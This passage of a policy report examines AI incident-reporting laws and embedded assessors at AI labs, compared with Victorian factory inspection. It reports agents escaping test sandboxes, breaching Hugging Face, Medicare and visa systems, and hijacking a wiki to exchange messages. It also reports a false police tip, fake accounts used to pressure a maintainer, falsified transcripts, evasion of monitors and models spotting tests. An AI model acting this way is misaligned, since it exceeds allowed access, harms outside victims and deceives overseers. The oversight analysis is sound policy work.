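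The AI Office was not satisfied with OpenAI's disclosure, according to Fischer and Presta. In October the Commission asked for more information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but a spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument would avoid some of the dispute over what counts as a reportable incident.

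Two other cases show how uncertain the duty to report is. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and made about 18,000 posts there in two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. In May, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software. Outside researchers revealed both incidents in September. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

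Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says it did, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had received an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed nothing on the wiki or RubyGems. The spokesperson may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. The EU does not publish incident reports, so outsiders cannot easily check.

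### Two slower disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

- **June:** The agent gets into the portal.
- **About August:** OpenAI discovers the breach.
- **September:** About a month after the discovery, OpenAI emails a general public inbox of the Australian government.
- **Late September:** The breach becomes public, and OpenAI later apologises for waiting until its internal investigation was finished.

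In Anthropic's case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there.

- **May and August:** The model submits 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processes.
- **October:** Anthropic discloses the episode, which it has also reported to the government.
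- **Mid-October:** Federal agencies publish their voluntary guidance on control incidents.

Up to five months therefore passed between the first application and the public disclosure. Hoefer gives more complete dates for another Anthropic incident. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

| Incident | From event to detection by the developer | From detection to telling those affected |
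|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | About 2 months | About 1 month |
| Philadelphia police | About 2 months | 1 to 2 weeks |

A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the reporting delay by nearly a month in Australia, but only by about a week in Philadelphia. In both cases, developers took longer to notice what their agents had done than to tell anyone. In a mill accident in 1850, there would have been almost no delay before detection, because people saw the strap catch the worker. Laws that only set a deadline after discovery don't speed up detection, and could even reward a developer for monitoring its agents less closely.

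### What incident databases contain and miss

Public databases collect reports of AI incidents whether or not the law requires anyone to report them. The AI Incident Database, set up by the non-profit Partnership on AI, has more than 2,000 reports. It covers tangible harm from AI systems in use, so it leaves out near misses and most events during a developer's own tests.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories about incidents. Between 21 July and 23 August 2026, it created at least five entries on the Hugging Face breach and its aftermath. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added that the models had breached four more platforms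 and taken data. Both entries can be right, since the agents took private code, but a reader could easily think they describe two separate attacks. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined the breach with incidents at Meta and Anthropic, which makes it seem that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all attacked Hugging Face.

The number of these entries reflects press coverage more than how often agents escape. The RubyGems incident took place in May but could not enter a news-based database until researchers exposed it in September. The databases also don't record how many agents were running, so a rising count might only mean that people were using more agents. Researchers can't reliably use capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents are missing, because databases that copy the same news stories are not independent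 lists.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident was as of July 2025. It proposes counting both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. The databases lack a shared definition, but they are still useful as collections of examples, just as accident details helped dock inspectors more than the totals did.

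### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to fix these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the victims and the developers themselves, and not through the legal reporting systems. It recommends that governments should:

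1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out "safe harbours", which protect developers that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

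The first two proposals would have made the greatest difference in 2026 because they would have removed the main arguments for not reporting the Hugging Face breach. Parliament took a similar step in factory law in 1906, when it allowed for notice of near misses. The fourth proposal addresses the problem that Hugging Face could see that an agent was attacking it but not whose agent it was. Factory inspectors never had this problem because everybody knew who owned a mill.

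The proposals would still miss some dangers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that laws such as RAISE give too much weight to how much computing power a model needed and too little to what it can do once it has tools and independence. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see how people use it, so if only developers had to report incidents, the worm would go unreported. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys an AI system.

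### The case against wide reporting duties

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than anyone can read. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a day, and an agent breaks through a control in one of every 100,000. That makes 100 real near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. If the developer's monitoring also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless tasks, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of its alarms will be real. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the main decisions California still has to make.

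Sensible rules could greatly reduce these numbers. A regulator could ask for one report per event, so that the 1,200 agents at OpenAI would count once. It could also require a report only after the developer's staff had confirmed that an agent gained access it was not supposed to have. That test is almost as easy to apply as the one in the Act of 1844, and OpenAI would have met it by 5 July. The American nuclear regulator already handles many minor reports by dismissing most of them after a brief screening.

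Liability is a more serious objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what someone suing the company would want. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to write vaguely or to avoid looking closely. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. American aviation has long had a similar protection. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

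A safe harbour could also protect a careless company from the people it has harmed. Hugging Face should not lose its right to compensation just because OpenAI filed a report. One compromise would bar courts from using the report itself but let them use the underlying records and testimony. The protection could also lapse if the developer reported late or left out important facts. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot scheme is reasonable, because nobody yet knows how much more candid such protection would make developers.

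Secrecy matters because an incident report may describe a flaw that attackers could use. The agents at OpenAI exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which many other organisations use. Publishing the details before the manufacturer had fixed the flaws would have put those organisations at risk. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI limited how much of its agents' raw reasoning METR could quote.

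This is a good argument against immediate publication but a weak one against confidential reports. OpenAI told Artifactory's manufacturer about one flaw on 6 July, the day after it found evidence of the compromise, without telling the public. A regulator could receive a short confidential warning at the same stage and publish a fuller account once a fix was available. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, likewise stresses getting useful information quickly to the people who can act on it. However, outsiders cannot check whether a regulator acted on a confidential report.

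### Comparison with factory accident notices

Factory accidents usually left an injured worker, whose family, workmates and doctor knew what had happened, so inspectors might hear about an accident even if the employer concealed it. AI incidents have this safeguard only when the victim can recognise an attack, as Hugging Face did. An abandoned wiki has no one to complain, and police cannot tell from a false tip that an AI model sent it. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but they can report only what they notice.

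Factory inspectors could rely on a fixed place of work, but investigators of AI incidents can do so only in part. An inspector who received an accident notice knew which mill to visit and could examine the shaft. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's systems, attacked another company's servers and used several public websites, so no single site held all the evidence. But most of the useful records were at OpenAI, and investigators learned a lot by working at its offices. They would have no comparable place to visit for a model that anyone can download and run at home.

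Record-keeping could work better for AI than it did for factories. A mill owner filled in his own register, and an inspector had few ways of checking it. Computer logs can capture every action an AI agent takes, along with much of its written reasoning, and METR received about 1,300 such transcripts. They were so long that METR had to rely heavily on AI to read them, and it warned that this AI was often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The advantage over factory registers depends on developers keeping complete logs where agents cannot alter them, which the federal guidance recommends but does not require.

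Workers can be witnesses in both mills and AI companies. An OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden activity in May, much as mill workers saw illegal hours long before an inspector did. Under the Act of 1833, a worker who planned to complain had to warn the mill owner first. SB 53 is better because it forbids retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers, but it mainly covers those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened its safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team who notices strange messages may have less protection. AI companies also need fewer people to watch each task than a mill did, so an agent can misbehave for weeks without any human witness.

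The practice of using lessons from one site to protect others transfers very well to AI. After studying one death on an unfenced shaft, inspectors could look for the same danger in hundreds of mills. In 2026, agents from several leading developers escaped cybersecurity tests in similar ways, and other companies found earlier incidents of their own once they started looking. Causes may be even more widely shared in AI, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A prompt warning from OpenAI on 27 June that agents were using a software store to communicate might have led other developers to check theirs. No law required OpenAI to send one, and GovAI notes that even the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn.

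On paper, these laws also penalise companies that fail to report AI incidents, though none has yet produced a fine for it. Bryant and May's penalty in 1898 was too small to deter concealment. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. A fine that large could change a company's behaviour even if the chance of being caught were small. But the penalties apply only to incidents that companies must report, so in California a developer could have kept quiet about a breach like Hugging Face's without breaking SB 53's reporting rule.

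## Outside examination of AI developers and their models

Incident reports reach officials only after something has gone wrong, and the developer usually decides whether to send one. To find a danger earlier, someone outside the company has to examine its models, its records and the way its staff work. At the end of 2026, the European Union could compel a developer to cooperate with such an examination. In Britain and the United States, outside examiners worked mainly by agreement with the companies, and those agreements limited what they could see and often what they could publish.

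### What governments can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. If these do not show whether the company is obeying the law, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses access risks a fine. But these articles do not allow officials to enter a developer's offices unannounced and question the people there.

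The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) objects that this threshold leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, when it can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ with this extra computation, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models one at a time, but it has to learn about their abilities first.

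Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, sometimes before their release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' consent. Its tests can go wrong. During one test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It reported no resulting harm. After publishing an incident report, the institute studied the model's behaviour further in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

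Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, at least seventeen months after the governor signed the law. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that how well these audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

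Most other governments have little capacity to examine AI developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared 24 countries using information public by the end of August. Most had set up the necessary institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether companies complied. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A survey of public documents would miss confidential testing agreements, so some governments may know more than these figures suggest.

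### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with much the same access as an employee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit such assessors, and the company announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

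Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information is commercially sensitive or could help criminals. Outsiders who have seen it can instead publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as possible. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

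OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay of a few weeks would matter little for a general study, but it could hold back a warning about a model until after its release.

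Both companies acted voluntarily, though under some political pressure. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

| Examination | What the examiners could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for ten working days, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Review and edit it |
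| METR's review of Anthropic's views on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff | Redact anything not already public, though METR could disclose that it had done so |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

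The test of Mythos 5.1 shows how much a conventional pre-release check depends on the developer. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. Such a check also misses models that a company uses internally but never releases, like the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued for examining the whole company periodically instead of each model at release.

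METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. All four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to unpublished information. Studying them over the same month made their practices easier to compare, much as the factory inspectors' joint meetings were supposed to produce uniform rules.

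### What the access has revealed

METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor a developer's own agents, and both exposed vulnerabilities that the companies had missed. One METR employee did this at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and another did it at OpenAI in the autumn with someone from Redwood Research. Testing the monitoring this way is more informative than reading a description of it, just as Horner learned more by searching the privies at Earby than by touring the mill.

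Preparing for an outside examination can itself uncover incidents that a developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

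Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger follow-up search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no further case as serious as the first four.

One person reading a transcript a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million transcripts. Any examiner must therefore rely on AI for most of the reading, and Anthropic used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude models. An outside assessor could check the result by using a different company's model to review a random sample of the transcripts.

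### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims with supporting arguments. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic lists the main weaknesses of its argument and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

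Anthropic's report did not need a regulator's approval, unlike the safety case for a North Sea platform. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes safety cases at that company, and internal reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read only the internal version of the report and agreed to the work before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July, its models carried a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment.

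Their reasons differed from Anthropic's, however. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated plan unnoticed is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. But this reassurance applies only to the models of July 2026, and it weakens as models become more capable.

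The reviewers could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Some models identify their situation as a possible test, which makes the results weaker evidence, as METR (2026) had warned in a review that March. The reviewers also had access to the internal report, and examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

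Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes to wording and method after hearing its comments. That is to the company's credit, but a veto can influence reviewers who know about it, even if the company never uses it.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. METR could only publish its objections, not send the report back.

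Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, offers another possible check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could ask for an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

During its longest stay at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If developers improve their models faster, regulators have less time to notice a problem and respond. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

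METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index that combines many benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference may have arisen because Anthropic underestimated its earlier models, or because other companies tuned theirs more closely to the benchmarks.

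Readers cannot fully check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

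Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the redactions, since METR itself might not want to help every developer speed up. But much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and other researchers could not offer their own interpretations. The redactions were also not narrow, although the work had begun two months before Anthropic announced its new terms.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about one of the company's own safety rules, an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold, had recently revised it and decided for itself whether its models had reached it, whereas a mill owner who disagreed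 with Horner about the nine-hour limit could not change the limit.

### How independent the assessors are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the AI writer SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

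METR's finances are more reassuring. It relies on donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also receives some support from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a little by advising the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR may not fully meet the operational requirement.

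METR's published work is evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, which an organisation trying to please the company would be very unlikely to do. Gyges's point about authority is much harder to answer. METR's staff need Anthropic's permission to stay, while bank examiners stay whether or not the bank likes their findings. None of the published reviews concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how the company would react to one that did.

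The Manchester Steam Users' Association is a close precedent. William Fairbairn founded it partly to keep government inspectors away from boilers. Gyges suspects that embedded evaluators could help AI companies avoid real oversight in the same way. But Amodei wrote that he wanted the evaluators to verify companies' commitments and report incidents, and Anthropic has supported some legislation. Whatever the motives, voluntary inspection reached fewer than one in five boilers, and AI developers in 2026 can decline to have assessors.

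Companies also have a legitimate reason to be careful about access, because outside assessors may be easier to attack than the developers themselves. METR had two security incidents early in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A breach of an organisation holding secrets from several leading developers could be much worse.

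### The powers of 1833 compared

| Power | Factory inspectors, 1833 | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry without consent | Any mill at work, day or night | No entry to offices, but can order access to a model | None | None |
| Compelled evidence | Could question anyone on oath | Documents and answers, backed by fines | None | None |
| Required records | Could prescribe registers | Technical documentation under the Act | None | None |
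| Published reports | To the home secretary, who laid them before Parliament | Does not publish incident reports | At its own discretion | Yes, after redactions |
| Prosecution | Could prosecute, and also try cases | Can fine and order corrections | None | None |
| Public pay | £1,000 a year each | Yes | Yes | Mostly private donations |

METR's staff see far more of Anthropic than an inspector responsible for 1,000 mills saw of any one of them. They can watch a project develop over weeks, and nobody has time to hide evidence before they arrive, as some mill owners did with under-age children. But they can stay only as long as Anthropic lets them, whereas a mill owner could not lawfully turn an inspector away.

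The difference in powers to compel evidence matters most when people have something to hide. An inspector could have a witness imprisoned for refusing to answer, whereas METR's interviews were voluntary. The AI Office can punish a company for a misleading answer, but it mostly questions the company in writing, as the royal commission did with mill owners before there were inspectors.

Horner designed the registers he needed and made the owners keep them. If METR finds that a developer's logs leave out something important, it can recommend better ones. The EU requires developers to keep technical documentation, but an investigator can learn little about what an agent did at a particular time from a description of how a company built the model.

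Inspectors' reports were edited too. Home Office officials often made Horner revise his, but those officials did not own mills. In the voluntary arrangements of 2026, the company under examination can remove material from the report, as if Henry Ashworth could have struck out passages about his own mill. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic has removed material is a valuable safeguard, because readers at least know that something is missing.

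The AI Office can impose much larger fines than the £20 available to a factory inspector, who also could not order a change to the design of a spinning machine. By early December it had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the factory inspectors used their weaker penalties within a few years. Neither METR nor the British institute can penalise anyone, so if a developer ignores them, they have to rely on publicity or persuade a body with enforcement powers to act.

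None of these examiners takes a fee from the company, so they are better placed than Gujarat's old auditors and than the first factory superintendents, who could legally have claimed half of a fine.

### Legislatures as inquirers

Legislators have also used the assessors' knowledge. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face breach and patterns in agents' behaviour across the industry on 30 September 2026, 71 days after OpenAI told the public of its role in the breach. METR had worked inside several of the main developers, whereas Sadler's committee had depended on workers who each knew one mill.

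Congress will probably hold more hearings after the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena, so Congress might obtain the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report. If Congress did this often, though, developers might show their assessors less.

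In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). An inquiry can establish that a law is needed without persuading the government to introduce one, as happened with the select committee on mine safety in 1835. An international agreement could cover developers outside Britain's reach, but it would probably take longer to negotiate than a British law would take to pass, and the AI Security Institute would meanwhile still depend on developers' consent.

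### Licences, reports and resilience

Some people want a developer to get a licence before it can train or release a very capable model. They mainly argue that one failure might do too much harm for anyone to learn from it. A licence would also put the burden of proof on the company, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. METR's reviews support this argument, since METR found that Anthropic had not proved its case and that nobody could make it do so before it continued.

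The same reviews show why licensing would be difficult. If even expert reviewers with inside information cannot confidently rule out misalignment, an official who demanded proof of its absence would have to refuse every advanced model. An official who accepted weaker evidence would need a standard for how much was enough. The American steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the same problem, because the law did not define a safe boiler. Opponents also worry that licensing would delay useful products and that large companies could bear the cost more easily than their rivals.

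Under a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that critics objected partly because the bill would also have overridden some state laws.

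Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that it set an enormously high bar for stopping a developer. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended its overall record, including its support for California's SB 53. The critics had a strong case that the bar for blocking a model was too high, because proof of an imminent catastrophe may come too late, and METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk at all.

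Others would rely on disclosure and incident reports for now. They argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good technical standards, and that a bad standard could be hard to remove. Reports cost companies little and build the knowledge later rules will need. OSHA's press releases show that publicity can change behaviour well beyond the workplace concerned. But the British railway inspectors' published findings were not enough to make continuous brakes compulsory before the Armagh crash.

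Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology itself. They call resilience the most neglected defence and urge governments to reform their institutions.

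Resilience does not require anyone to identify the dangerous model in advance. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether it came from a criminal, a licensed model or a downloaded one. Better-built boilers may similarly have saved lives before Parliament acted. But preparation takes time and money, and the people who need protection often don't control either. Resilience also helps least when the damage is sudden and irreversible, which is what supporters of licensing fear most.
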